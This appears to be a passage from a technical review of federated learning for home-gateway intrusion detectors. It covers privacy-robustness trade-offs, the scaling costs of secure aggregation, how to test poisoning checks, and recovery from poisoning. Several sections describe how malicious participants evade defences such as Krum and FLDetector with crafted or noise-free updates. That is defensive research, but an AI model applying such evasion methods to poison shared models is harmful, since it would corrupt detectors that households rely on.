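The conflict is sharpest when each gateway adds enough noise to protect itself without relying on noise from the others. Take a detector with 2,000 parameters, a length limit of 1 on each update and noise with a standard deviation of 1 on each parameter, as in the earlier comparison of noise arrangements. The noise on an update typically has a length of about 45, while the update itself has a length of at most 1. The squared distance between two honest updates is about 4,000, with a standard deviation of about 126. A malicious update that points in exactly the opposite direction adds at most 4 to that distance on average,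 so a check that compares distances, such as Krum, has almost no chance of detecting it.

The noise also means the server can no longer reject every update longer than 1, because honest updates now have a length of about 45. A malicious gateway can leave out the noise and send a poisoned update of length 45 instead. Even if 99 honest gateways all pushed in the same direction, their combined push would be at most 99, so the malicious gateway would have almost half the influence of all the others together.

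Palanciyan's master's thesis from Delft, *Privacy Robustness Trade-Off Analysis in Decentralised Federated learning* (2025), tested how privacy protection affects the detection of attackers in simulated networks without a server. Stronger protection tended to produce more false alarms and more missed attackers, because the noise and masks obscured the measurements used for detection.

If a trusted server adds the noise after combining the updates, the conflict largely disappears, and privacy can even help because the limit on how much one participant can change the result also applies to malicious participants. With an ε of 0.1 for each participant, ten malicious participants together can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e, or about 2.7. If the finished model had a 1% chance of accepting a camera's scanning traffic, they could raise it to at most 2.7%. But such a server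 sees every update, which secure aggregation was meant to prevent.

### The limit between privacy, robustness and accuracy

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, proved how much accuracy a system must give up when participants protect their data from the server and some of them are malicious. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error is at least

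d / (ε²nm²) + (f/n) · 1 / (ε²m²) + (f/n) · G²

n is the number of participants, f the number of malicious ones, m the number of samples per participant and d the number of parameters. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and G measures how much the honest participants' data differ.

The first term comes from privacy alone, the third from robustness alone, and the middle term from requiring both. The middle term equals the first multiplied by f/d, so with ten malicious participants and a detector with 2,000 parameters, it is a two-hundredth of the first. Ten times as many samples per participant makes the first two terms a hundred times smaller but doesn't change the third. A federation with plenty of data is therefore limited mainly by its share of malicious participants and by how uneven its data are.

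These figures are for the best possible method. Allouah and colleagues found a rule that reaches the limit, up to logarithmic factors, on a class of well-behaved problems. It considers every group left after removing f participants and averages the group whose updates vary least in their most variable direction. With ten malicious participants out of 100, there are about 17 trillion groups, too many to check. With three out of 15 there are 455, so a consortium could use the rule. For the ordinary median, the guarantee on the middle term is worse by a factor of d, so in the example the extra error could be ten times the error from privacy instead of a two-hundredth of it.

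The proof concerns a simple task, estimating an average, and requires very strong privacy. With 100 participants holding 1,000 samples each, it applies only when ε is below about 0.007. The privacy guarantee covers single samples, not whole households. The formula is therefore a better guide to how losses in accuracy scale than to the accuracy an operator should expect.

The limit applies when everything a participant sends must be private by itself, which in practice means that each participant adds its own noise. Cryptography can remove this requirement. In Giskard, committees add the noise to a hidden total, so each answer can have much less noise, but participants must trust that enough committee members are honest.

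### What leaks, what each approach catches and whom to trust

| Approach | What leaks beyond the new model | What it catches | What participants must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping groups (FedGT) | sums of small groups | names participants whose poisoning shows up on the server's test data, with many errors if data are uneven | a server that follows the rules and does not combine sums across rounds |
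| Random clusters (ClusterGuard) | the sum of each cluster | whole clusters with a suspicious sum, including their honest members | enough honest members in each cluster |
| Proofs about size (RoFL) | whether each participant passed | oversized updates, but not backdoors on rare inputs | the cryptography, and that not too many participants collude with the server |
| Krum on secret shares (Egger and Bitar) | distances between updates | updates far from the rest | that no participant colludes with the server |
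| Krum on secret shares (FORTA) | differences between updates, which are enough to recover each one | updates far from the rest | the server, in effect |
| Two servers (FLiPD) | nothing further | some outliers, without naming anyone | that the two servers do not collude |
| Hidden median (Giskard) | noisy counts | names nobody, but limits each participant's influence | that fewer than a quarter of participants are malicious |
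| Secure enclave | the list of suspects, if the program releases one | whatever the chosen check can catch | the hardware and the program inside it |

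## Counting the cost as nodes are added

Every participant that joins a federation sends another update, which the server has to receive, add to the total and perhaps compare with all the others. Some of this work grows in proportion to the number of participants, and some grows with its square. An operator can estimate most of it on paper before buying hardware.

### A budget for one round

A round has five costs:

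- each participant's traffic, which is the size of the model, once down and once up;
- each participant's training, which grows with the samples, the passes over them and the size of the model;
- the server's work in combining the updates;
- the extra messages and computation that keep updates private;
- the participant check.

The server has to wait for the slowest participant, so

round time = longest (download + training + upload) + server time

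The autoencoder in the Raspberry Pi testbed is a small example, with layers of 31, 32, 16, 32 and 31 units. Connecting the 31 inputs to the first 32 neurons takes 31 × 32 weights and 32 biases, or 1,024 parameters. The other connections take 528, 544 and 1,023 parameters, for a total of 3,119. At four bytes per parameter, an update is 12.5 KB, close to the 12.6 KB that Chaudhary and colleagues report.

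Software can make a message larger than its parameters alone. The flood detector that Doriguzzi-Corin and colleagues used has about 4,600 parameters if its first layer reads all 110 inputs at once. Those parameters should take 18.6 KB, but the model takes 37.5 KB. They point out that a TensorFlow model also contains its architecture and training settings, so measuring the message is more reliable than estimating its size from the parameter count.

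Chaudhary and colleagues do not report how long training took, but the computation is small. An hour of traffic gives 60 one-minute windows. With 100 passes over them and roughly 9,400 multiplications per window, a round needs about 56 million multiplications, which a Raspberry Pi can do in under a second. Loading data and starting the software will probably take longer than that. *Optimizing Federated Learning for Scalable Power-demand Forecasting in Microgrids* (2025) reports 70 to 100 seconds per round on Raspberry Pi 4B boards, which can serve as a more cautious estimate.

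A Raspberry Pi 4 drew 4.64 watts on average while running a trained attack detector, according to *Deep Learning for Cyber Threat Detection and Mitigation in Healthcare-IoT* (2026). At that power, 100 seconds of training uses 0.13 watt-hours. One such round every hour would use about 3 watt-hours a day, compared with 111 for running the detector continuously. The extra energy for training is negligible for a gateway on mains power but might matter for a battery-powered sensor.

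The *RELIEF* (2026) experiments recorded each device's training time, communication time, time spent waiting for slower devices, power, energy and upload size in every round. All six are worth logging on real boards. The waiting time shows whether one slow gateway is holding up the rest.

### What the testbed saved

Chaudhary and colleagues calculate that federated training transferred 378 KB over five hours, compared with 4.5 MB for central training. In each of five hourly rounds, each of the three routers sent 12.6 KB and received another 12.6 KB. For central training, each router handled 1.5 MB of message records.

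That is a twelvefold saving, but it depends on the schedule. With a new round every ten minutes, as described elsewhere, there would be 30 rounds and 2.27 MB, and the saving would fall to twofold.

Whether federated learning reduces traffic also depends on what central training sends. The detector needs only 31 measurements per minute, which fit in 124 bytes. If the three routers had sent those instead of raw records, central training would have moved about 112 KB, less than a third of the federated traffic. For a detector this small, keeping the measurements on the router is a better argument for federated learning than saving traffic.

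### Checking updates in the clear

Rules such as Krum compare every update with every other. With n participants there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 participants need 4,950 comparisons and 10,000 need about 50 million. Each comparison takes one subtraction, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The table assumes a server that does a modest ten billion such operations a second. The larger model has 11 million parameters, about as many as the image classifier ResNet-18.

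| Model | Participants | Upload from each | Total the server receives | Time to compare all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 100 | 12.5 KB | 1.25 MB | 0.005 seconds |
| Autoencoder | 10,000 | 12.5 KB | 125 MB | 47 seconds |
| Image classifier | 100 | 44 MB | 4.4 GB | 16 seconds |
| Image classifier | 10,000 | 44 MB | 440 GB | 46 hours |

A server that can read the updates can therefore practically compare all pairs of autoencoder updates, even with 10,000 gateways. With a model 3,500 times larger, this is impractical unless the server compares fewer participants or shorter versions of their updates.

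The larger model also burdens participants, mainly through its network traffic. A Jetson Orin Nano, a small board with a graphics processor, trains ResNet-18 on a batch of 64 images in 0.39 seconds using 1.43 joules, according to *DART* (2025). At that rate, a pass over 6,400 images would take 39 seconds. Sending the resulting 44 MB update would take about 35 seconds on a home connection that uploads 10 megabits a second, and over 23 minutes on a ZigBee radio at its nominal top speed.

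Most attack detectors fall between these two sizes. In *An Efficient Privacy-preserving Intrusion Detection Scheme for UAV Swarm Networks* (2025), drones train a detector together. Each drone sends 3.45 MB and receives 3.45 MB per round, a total of 345 MB over 50 rounds, and uses about half of its processor capacity. Doriguzzi-Corin and colleagues mention that security researchers also use language models such as BERT, which can exceed 1 GB, the entire memory of the Raspberry Pi 3B+ in the testbed. In *EFFEKT* (2026), a system for adapting large pretrained models, a full training run on 12 small boards used about 3.5 kilowatt-hours.

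### What hiding the updates adds

In the original secure aggregation protocol, every participant agrees on keys with every other one, so the number of messages the server has to pass on grows with the square of the number of participants (Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues, *DisAgg*, 2026).

This overhead is largest relative to the update when the model is small. Suppose each gateway exchanges 200 bytes of keys and secret shares with every other gateway. With 100 gateways, each exchanges about 20 KB, which is more than the 12.5 KB update. With 10,000, each exchanges about 2 MB, 160 times the update. For the 44 MB image classifier, the same 2 MB would add less than 5%.

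The measured overhead is consistently noticeable but bearable with a few hundred participants. *One-Shot Secure Aggregation* (2025) describes a protocol for small connected devices in which each participant's computing time grew in proportion to the number of participants, entirely because of the pairwise masks. In *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), extra masking against reconstruction attacks added 1.6 seconds for the user and 6.0 seconds for the server per round with 256 participants. *SoK* (2026), a survey of cryptographic training with differential privacy, finds that communication for aggregation can take up to 95% of the total run time, and that clipping each training example separately can make local training up to ten times slower if implemented naively.

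Homomorphic encryption requires more resources. *DSFL* (Herath, Rahulamathavan and colleagues, 2025) compares it with plain averaging and with the paper's own design, in which two servers check masked updates in groups. The tests used ten participants and a powerful workstation.

| Method | Time per round | Message size |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 22.4 ms | 512 KB |
| Two servers with a participant check | 55.9 ms | 1,088 KB |
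| Homomorphic encryption, no check | 1,020.3 ms | 13.2 MB |

The two-server design needs little computation because it only adds noise and sums numbers, but participants have to trust that the servers do not collude. Morona-Mínguez, Pérez-González and Pedrouzo-Ulloa (2026), in *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation*, point out that when participants share the encryption key, the noise needed for safe joint decryption can easily double the data sent. Their scheme avoids this, but it can only compute averages, so it cannot run a robust rule.

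### The same comparisons under encryption

The limit on scale comes from comparing hidden updates. Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) note in *PRoVeFL* that the comparisons in robust rules still take a lot of computation on encrypted numbers. In their system, several servers calculate on encrypted updates, then decrypt the results multiplied by a secret random number, so they can rank the results without learning their true values. The researchers report that it runs up to 100 times faster than Prio and up to ten times faster than ELSA, two earlier designs. But Krum still needs a distance for every pair of participants, so going from 100 participants to 10,000 multiplies the number of distances by about 10,000. If the distances for 100 participants took one second, those for 10,000 would take almost three hours.

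Other designs put the burden on the participants. In Egger and Bitar's version of Krum on secret shares, each participant's traffic for the distances between updates grows with the square of the number of participants. At eight bytes per distance, that is 40 KB per participant with 100 participants and 400 MB with 10,000, compared with 12.5 KB for the update being checked.

Touat and colleagues designed Giskard, the hidden median, to avoid this growth, and in relative terms they succeeded. When the network grows from 1,000 participants to a million, with a tenth of them malicious, the traffic of the busiest participant grows only about fivefold. But it grows from 392 GB to 1.99 TB, and those figures are for the median of a single parameter, with ten questions. For the autoencoder's 3,119 parameters, the busiest of 1,000 participants would have to move over a petabyte per round. (They counted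 the messages instead of sending them.)

The share of malicious participants affects the figure even more than the size of the network does. With a million participants, it is 146 GB if 5% are malicious and 3.09 petabytes if 20% are. The corrupt share of each committee must stay below a quarter, and as the overall share approaches that limit, only very large committees reliably stay under it.

### Sampling, sparser keys and compression

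The simplest way to reduce traffic is to use only some participants in each round. Doriguzzi-Corin and colleagues had most of their methods pick six of 13, and plain averaging used 34.6 MB of traffic in total. DAFL and FedSBS sent the model to all 13 every round and used 72 MB. FLAD, the only method that learned to recognise web floods, used 52 MB, about 50% more than plain averaging.

Sampling also reduces the number of comparisons. If the server picks 1,000 of 100,000 gateways, it compares about 500,000 pairs instead of five billion. But each gateway then appears once in 100 rounds on average, so a check that relies on a participant's record takes 100 times as many rounds to build that record.

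Participants in secure aggregation can also share keys with only a small random set of neighbours, as in SecAgg+, a later version of the original protocol. If each gateway has 100 neighbours, the 2 MB of keys in the earlier example falls back to 20 KB, however many gateways there are. But the server can then unmask a participant's update if all of that participant's neighbours collude with the server. Zhao and colleagues warn that the server and colluding participants might influence the choice of neighbours.

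The ClusterGuard protocol keeps each gateway's running time nearly constant between 100 and 500 participants. However, to check the clusters, the server has to remove a separate mask from each one, which means 30 masks instead of one for 300 participants in clusters of ten. Larger clusters save the server time, but removing an attacker then also removes more honest gateways.

DisAgg instead has a small committee of participants add up the updates. Every other participant splits its update into secret shares for the committee, whose members return only sums. Mehmood and colleagues report that it is 4.6 times faster than the previous best protocol for 100,000 participants and updates of 100,000 numbers. Committee members carry more traffic than the other participants, so an operator would want them to be gateways with good connections.

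Compression helps with both traffic and checking. Rounding each parameter to eight bits cuts the autoencoder's update to 3.1 KB. Under secure aggregation, each value needs enough bits to hold the total, and the sum of 100 eight-bit values takes 15 bits, so the update shrinks only to 5.8 KB. Participants must round before they mask, because masked numbers look random and do not compress.

For the comparisons, a participant can multiply its update by a random matrix to get a much shorter list of numbers, and the distances between these lists are close to the distances between the full updates. *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression* (2025) combines this with homomorphic encryption. By a standard formula, about 700 numbers per update are enough to keep all squared distances among 100 participants within 25% of their true values, whatever the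 size of the model. That makes the image classifier's updates over 15,000 times shorter, but the autoencoder's only about four times shorter.

An attacker who knows the matrix in advance can choose a harmful change that disappears in the short version. The server should therefore draw a new matrix each round, after the participants have committed to their updates.

### Adding up along the way

In a network with several layers, routers can combine updates before passing them on. In the testbed, router R3 reaches the coordinator through R2. R2 adds R3's weights to its own and sends the coordinator the sum, with a count of two.

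This saves one 12.6 KB transmission per round on the link between R2 and the coordinator, which hardly matters. In a tree with 1,000 routers below one link, the saving is large because that link carries 12.5 KB instead of 12.5 MB.

When routers combine updates along the way, the coordinator can no longer tell who sent what. Suppose the routers' honest values for one parameter are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, but R3 sends −5. R2 adds this to its own value, so the coordinator receives 0.4 from R1, and −4.5 with a count of two from R2. It can see that something is wrong in R2's branch, but not whether R2 or R3 caused it. R2 could also change R3's weights, or claim a count of 20 to gain influence. Krum, the median and any record of individual routers all need the separate values, so the coordinator cannot use them within a branch.

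Like secure aggregation, the arrangement hides R3's weights from the coordinator, but it exposes them in full to R2. It therefore weakens detection without giving R3 the privacy that cryptography would.

R2 could check its children's updates before adding them, but this works only if R2 is honest. Alternatively, each router could sign a compressed version of its update, which R2 forwards unchanged with the sum. The signature stops R2 from altering the compressed version, and the coordinator can compare these versions across all the routers. But it cannot be sure that they match the full updates unless it occasionally asks for the full updates and checks them.

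### Whether a larger crowd protects the detector

A larger federation dilutes a single attacker. If the server limits the length of each update, one malicious gateway among 100 can move the average by at most a hundredth of the limit, and one among 10,000 by at most a ten-thousandth. Adding homes does not dilute malware that exploits a flaw in a popular camera, because the number of infected homes grows in proportion to the number that own the camera.

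Sampling brings chance into it, because a round can include far more malicious participants than the federation does on average. If f of n participants are malicious and the server picks m at random, the probability of a malicious majority is

P = Σ C(f, k) · C(n − f, m − k) / C(n, m), summed over every k above m/2

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. Take 10,000 gateways, of which 2,000 are malicious. If the server picks ten, the probability is about 0.6% per round. That sounds safe, but over 200 rounds the chance of at least one such round is 72%. Krum's guarantee, which covers three malicious participants in ten, would lapse in about 12% of rounds. If the server picks 50, the probability of a malicious majority falls to about one in two million.

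Touat and colleagues use the same formula to size their committees and aim for fewer than one failure in a trillion. A looser target may be enough for training rounds, as long as the operator tests each new model and can go back to an earlier one.

Adding nodes protects the detector only to the extent that joining the federation is expensive. At Shejwalkar and colleagues' $25 per device, making up a fifth of the federation would cost an attacker about $6,000 with 1,000 honest gateways and $625,000 with 100,000. These figures apply only if the server requires real devices, and open enrolment can cancel the benefit of size altogether.

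An operator can also slow enrolment. If the server lets the number of participants that count towards the average grow by at most 1% a week, an attacker who took every new place would need about five months to make up a fifth of them. Honest new customers would also have to wait to be counted, but they could use the detector in the meantime.

Control over enrolment matters for reputation systems too. In the design by Herath and colleagues, every participant starts with the same credit, loses some whenever the check excludes it, and has to leave when the credit runs out. An attacker who can enrol again under a new name starts again with full credit.

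## Testing the participant check and acting on a flagged node

Any system that expels participants, or reduces their credit as Herath and colleagues' design does, will sometimes punish honest ones. Before acting on a flag, an operator needs to know how many malicious participants the check misses and how many honest ones it wrongly flags. Published tests are often a poor guide to either, because their data, attacks or measurements make the check look more accurate than it would be in real homes.

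### Why the test data matter

Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, reviewed 50 leading papers on defences against poisoning. About 30% used only MNIST, an easy-to-learn set of handwritten digits, and about half spread the data evenly among participants. The researchers then re-tested three defences, mostly with 20% of participants malicious.

An attack designed to defeat the trimmed mean reduced accuracy by less than 1% on MNIST but by as much as 50% on a collection of small photographs. FLDetector, which predicts each participant's next update, made no mistakes on slightly disturbed MNIST data but missed every malicious participant on FEMNIST, which contains the handwriting of thousands of people. When the task is easy and the data are similar, honest updates lie close together, so a malicious one stands out. Households differ from one another, as FEMNIST's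 writers do, so malicious updates may be harder to detect among them.

A sceptic should therefore ask for results on attack traffic. Even the 2026 comparison by Chen and colleagues, which was meant to be realistic, included no network traffic.

### The Dirichlet split

Researchers rarely have data from a real federation, so they divide an existing dataset among simulated participants. The usual method is the Dirichlet split. For each class of traffic, such as web floods, it draws random shares that add up to 1 and gives each participant its share of that class. The concentration parameter, α, controls how unequal the shares are. With n participants, the average share is 1/n and the standard deviation is

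√( (1/n)(1 − 1/n) / (nα + 1) )

| α | Average share with ten participants | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.9 points |
| 1 | 10% | 9 points |
| 0.5 | 10% | 12 points |
| 0.1 | 10% | 21 points |

Participants have nearly the same data at α = 100, but at α = 0.1 a single participant holds more than half of a given class about three-quarters of the time. Alkazaz tested FedSecure at α = 1, 0.5 and 0.1; the last two are the moderately and very uneven settings from the earlier comparison. At α = 1, plain averaging reached an F1 score of 0.892 without an attack.

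Whether a defence appears to work can depend on how the data is split among participants. Khan and colleagues compared the Dirichlet split with another common one, which sorts participants into groups and gives each group extra samples of one class. In the grouped split, participants have about equal amounts of data, and members of a group have nearly the same mixture of classes. The table shows the accuracy of the trimmed mean on pictures of clothing.

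| Split | Attack | Mildest setting | Most uneven setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped | none | 89% | 84% |
| Dirichlet | none | 88% | 86% |
| Grouped | yes | 84% | 75% |
| Dirichlet | yes | 80% | 59% |

The two splits give similar results without an attack, but under attack, a paper that used the grouped split could report 75% where the Dirichlet split gives 59%.

The Dirichlet split also has a weakness when used for attack traffic, because it varies only the proportions of each class. In Alkazaz's simulation, every participant's harmless traffic comes from the same pool of 105 devices, so no household has a camera that nobody else owns. Alkazaz also appears to have rescaled the measurements over the whole dataset before dividing it, which a real federation could not do without sharing statistics. A better test would add a split by device, with some devices belonging to a single participant,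 to measure how often the check wrongly flags unusual households.

### Faults in the datasets

The common intrusion datasets have faults that can make any detector look good. Chen, Zhao and colleagues tested reconstruction attacks on KDD99 in *FedDef*. Tavallaee and colleagues found in 2009 that about three quarters of that dataset's records were duplicates, so a detector can score well by memorizing a few common ones. Liu, Engelen and colleagues reported in 2022 that CSE-CIC-IDS2018, one of the two datasets in the GShield test, and its predecessor both contain wrong labels and errors in how software grouped packets into connections. A label-flipping test on either dataset therefore starts with some labels already wrong.

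N-BaIoT has a different problem, since about 92% of its samples are malicious. Khan and colleagues showed how such imbalance can hide an attack's damage. They removed 90% of the training pictures from nine of ten classes and attacked a model that used the trimmed mean. Overall accuracy was 48%, higher than the 43% under attack with balanced data. But the average accuracy over the ten classes was only 27%, because the one large class withstood the attack better than the others.

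Most of these datasets were also each recorded in a single laboratory over a few days or weeks, with no residents buying new devices or going on holiday. An operator should remove duplicates, use corrected labels where they exist, report each kind of attack separately and compare the results with those of a detector that flags everything. The operator still needs to run a trial on its own gateways, with the check recording flags but not acting on them.

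### Choosing the attackers

A test should include several shares of malicious participants, starting with zero. In Alkazaz's test, Krum lost ten points on very uneven traffic even with no malicious participants, a loss that readers could otherwise have blamed on an attack. The same paper uses a "robustness score", which divides the F1 score under attack by the F1 score without one. The paper's figures for label flipping give Krum 90% and FedSecure 97%. A useless detector with an F1 score of 0.5 in both conditions would get 100%, so the results should include both F1 scores.

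A test with a very small share of malicious participants can also make a defence look better than it is. Khan and colleagues simulated a federation of more than 300,000 participants, and an attack by fewer than 2% of them had no effect on plain averaging. Any defence would have seemed to work there, so the test needs a run with no defence to show that the attack does harm.

The test server should also choose participants at random, as a real one would. Many experiments instead put a fixed number of attackers in every round. Chen and colleagues calculated that if the server picks ten of 100 participants, an attacker who wants four of their own in nearly every round must control at least 71 of the 100.

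A test of the check should include attackers who know how it works. Khan and colleagues designed an attack on FLDetector in which each malicious participant calculates the update the server expects from it, then adds a harmful change about as large as the usual prediction error. In a test on photographs with 20 malicious participants out of 100, the check missed two thirds of them and flagged 17% of the honest ones, so it flagged about twice as many honest participants as malicious ones. On the MNIST handwritten digits it missed all 20, although it had made no errors against simpler attacks on the same data.

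Attacking the system is the part of a test that takes the most work, and developers have little reason to break their own system. Mat Weldon of the UK's Office for National Statistics said in an interview for NIST that designing a new federated system is easier than attacking it to find its flaws, because each new design has many parts that need separate testing. A hijacked gateway can both poison data and alter updates, but researchers usually test defences against the two separately, according to *SoK*, a 2025 benchmark (not the survey of cryptographic training with the same short title).

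### Four figures instead of one

The test should report the accuracy of the finished model, the success rate of any backdoor, the share of malicious participants missed and the share of honest ones accused. One figure cannot stand in for another. In Alkazaz's backdoor test, with 30% of participants malicious, plain averaging kept an F1 score of 0.743 on normal inputs while the backdoor worked 91% of the time. With FedSecure, the backdoor worked 12% of the time. (Alkazaz says the backdoor left the normal score unchanged, but the paper's own table gives 0.831 for the same data without an attack. The 0.743 matches the score for more uneven data, so one of the figures may be misplaced.)

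Accuracy should also be reported for each participant. On FEMNIST, an attack reduced the overall accuracy of a model trained with the trimmed mean from 82% to 66%, and accuracy was below 66% for most participants. Only 4% of the papers in Khan and colleagues' review reported results for individual participants.

Simulations are small, so they can easily give a poor estimate of how often a check accuses honest participants. Suppose a check accuses none of 80 honest participants. Its true rate of false accusations could still be as high as 3.7%, because a check with that rate would accuse none of the 80 about one time in 20. In a federation with 990 honest gateways, that rate would mean about 36 false accusations. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 honest participants and no false accusations.

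### What the testing tools standardise

Software libraries make it easier to run several defences under the same conditions. In ByzFL, by González and colleagues, one configuration file sets the number of participants, how the data is split among them, the attacks, the aggregation rules and the number of repeat runs. Two of its attacks search for the strength that moves the aggregation rule's output furthest from the average of the honest participants' updates, so they simulate an attacker who knows the rule.

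ByzFL also prevents researchers from reporting only the attack their method handles best. For each attack, it records the highest accuracy the model reached, then reports the lowest of these figures. If the model reached 90%, 85% and 40% under three attacks, the result is 40%. But because it uses the highest accuracy under each attack, the result can miss a later collapse in accuracy, as can the measure that Shejwalkar and colleagues used.

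| Tool | What it standardises | What a gateway operator must add |
|---|---|---|
| ByzFL | aggregation rules, attacks on accuracy, uneven splits, worst result over all attacks | attack traffic, backdoors, counts of missed and accused participants, a run without attackers (the published example starts at one) |
| Chen and colleagues' library | random selection, slow and unreliable participants, results averaged over the last rounds | attack traffic and participant checks |
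| *BackFed* (2025) | backdoor attacks and defences on images and language | attack traffic |
| Lavaur and colleagues' tools | label flipping against intrusion detectors, extendable to other models and datasets | altered updates and backdoors |

### How many of the accused are guilty

A federation has 1,000 gateways, of which ten are malicious. A check catches 90% of malicious participants and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. It flags nine culprits and about 20 innocent households, so only 31% of the accused are guilty. In general, if a share p of participants are malicious, and the check catches a share t of them and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the guilty share of the accused is

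p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

The same check gives very different results as the number of malicious gateways changes.

| Malicious gateways out of 1,000 | Culprits flagged | Innocent households flagged | Guilty share of the accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 20 | 4% |
| 10 | 9 | 19.8 | 31% |
| 100 | 90 | 18 | 83% |
| 200 | 180 | 16 | 92% |

A laboratory test with 20% malicious participants makes accusations look much more reliable than they would be in a federation where 1% are malicious, and when no participants are malicious, every accusation is false.

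The obvious remedy is to wait for several flags before acting. If mistakes in different rounds were independent, an honest household would be flagged twice in a row with probability 0.02 × 0.02, or one in 2,500. Requiring three flags in five rounds would work better, because a malicious participant could go unflagged in two of the rounds and still be caught.

The check's mistakes are correlated across rounds, because a household with an unusual camera sends unusual updates every time. Suppose ten of the 990 honest households are unusual and the check flags each of them 90% of the time, while it flags the other 980 about 1.1% of the time. The overall false-positive rate is still 2%.

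| Rule | Culprits flagged | Innocent, if mistakes are independent | Innocent, if ten households are unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flag | 9 | 19.8 | 19.8 |
| Two flags in a row | 8.1 | 0.4 | 8.2 |
| Three flags in five rounds | 9.9 | 0.1 | 9.9 |

Under the last rule, the operator expects almost no false accusations, but half of the accused are innocent. More rounds would not help, because they remove accusations caused by chance, while honest nodes that are unusual would still be flagged. In the 2019 survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, Kairouz and colleagues described this as a conflict between robustness and fairness, since a system that discards updates far from the median will also discard those of users who are merely uncommon.

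An attacker who knows the rule can also choose to poison only two rounds in five. This weakens the attack, but the flags will rarely add up to three.

A second test that looks for something else helps more than repeating the first. For instance, the gateway could search its own devices' traffic for known signs of infection, which do not depend on whether the household is unusual. If this search finds 80% of infected devices and wrongly reports 1% of clean homes, then of the nine culprits and 20 innocents flagged in one round, it would confirm about seven culprits and 0.2 innocents. (This assumes that the culprits have infected devices and honest gateways.)

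### What to do about a flagged participant

Because most flagged gateways are honest, the first response should be mild and easy to reverse. The operator can reduce a flagged participant's weight in the average while it investigates. In the example, the ten malicious gateways start with 1% of the total weight, assuming equal weights. If the server cuts all 29 flagged gateways to a quarter of their weight, the malicious share falls to 0.33%. Excluding them reduces it to 0.10%, which comes from the one malicious gateway the check missed, but also removes the contributions of 20 honest households.

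Temporary exclusion is appropriate for a participant that is flagged repeatedly. The server can keep receiving and checking its updates without adding them to the model, so it can tell when the participant has returned to normal. The household should still receive the shared detector so that it stays protected. If its devices are unusual, the shared model may raise false alarms about them, and a version trained further on the household's gateway would work better.

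Permanently excluding a participant requires evidence other than unusual updates, such as a gateway failing software verification or several devices using the same certificate at once. In a consortium, expelling a member may be a breach of contract, and the member will want to see the evidence.

For home gateways, the most useful response is often to look behind the gateway. In the attack that Nguyen and colleagues demonstrated in 2020, the gateway is honest and an infected device supplies the poison. Excluding the gateway would protect the model but leave the infected camera in the house. The operator could proceed in this order:

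1. Verify the gateway's software remotely. If it fails, treat the gateway as hijacked and ignore its reports.
2. Run an older detector, trained before the flags began, on the gateway. It should report only the type of device and whether it found signs of infection, so that traffic stays in the home.
3. If it finds an infected device, isolate the device and tell the household how to reset or replace it.
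4. Delete the traffic that the gateway has collected from that device since the probable date of infection, because the gateway would otherwise train on it again.
5. Restore the gateway's normal weight after several clean rounds.

If the search finds only a device that no other household owns, that device probably explains the flags. The operator should record it so that future checks compare the household with its own past.

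### Removing damage already done

Excluding an attacker does not remove what the model has already learned from it. A check that needs several rounds of evidence will always act late, and honest participants may have too few examples of the affected traffic to correct the error.

The simplest repair is to return to an earlier model. Old models need little storage, about 110 MB for a year of hourly versions of the Raspberry Pi autoencoder. However, *FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) points out that the server does not know in which round the attack began. An operator can narrow this down by testing the stored models on the traffic that the backdoor lets through. Going back also discards everything learned since, including the behaviour of new devices.

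Retraining from the start without the malicious participants is the most reliable repair, and researchers judge other repairs against it. It takes a lot of resources for a large model, but 200 rounds of training a small detector would use only about 5 MB of traffic per gateway, a small load for most home connections. The gateways must still have their old training data, or enough new data to replace it.

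FedRecover reduces the participants' work by estimating most of their updates. The server must have stored every model and every update from the original training, which it then repeats without the malicious participants. It cannot just replay the stored updates, because honest participants calculated them for models that were already poisoned. When Cao and colleagues tried this, the result was little better than guessing.

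The server therefore corrects each stored update for the difference between the old model and the new one:

estimated update = stored update + H · (new model − old model)

H describes how fast the participant's update changes as the model changes. Suppose a parameter was 2.0 in round 50 of the original training, and an honest gateway's gradient for it was 0.30. In round 50 of the repeated training, the parameter is 1.5. If H is 0.4, the gateway's gradient would be about 0.30 + 0.4 × (1.5 − 2.0) = 0.10. The server estimates H from rounds in which the gateway computed its update exactly.

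These exact rounds also stop errors from building up. In a test with 2,000 rounds, Cao and colleagues asked for exact updates in the first 20 rounds, the last five and every tenth round between them, about 222 rounds in all. The server also asked for an exact update whenever an estimate was unusually large. With 40 of 100 participants planting a backdoor in a digit classifier, the method saved participants 88% of the work of retraining. The method and retraining both left an error rate of 7% and reduced the backdoor's success rate to 1%.

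Khan and colleagues found FedRecover less effective. It recovered well on simple images but remained 11 percentage points below normal accuracy on FEMNIST and 19 points below on photographs. In one comparison where participants did the same amount of work, ordinary retraining for 40 rounds reached 80% accuracy and FedRecover reached 76%. The server also had to store about 200 GB for a digit classifier. Cao and colleagues found that FedRecover coped with most mistakes in the list of malicious participants, but Khan and colleagues found that when the check missed 30% of malicious participants and wrongly accused 30% of honest ones, accuracy on FEMNIST recovered to only 67%, compared with 82% without an attack. FEMNIST's participants differ more, so Khan and colleagues' result is probably the better guide for households.

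Later methods belong to federated unlearning, which aims to remove a participant's influence from a finished model. *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) introduces Crab, which stores only the most informative rounds and restarts from a model that the attackers had not yet affected much. *FedUP* (2025) removes particular connections from the poisoned network without the malicious participants' cooperation.

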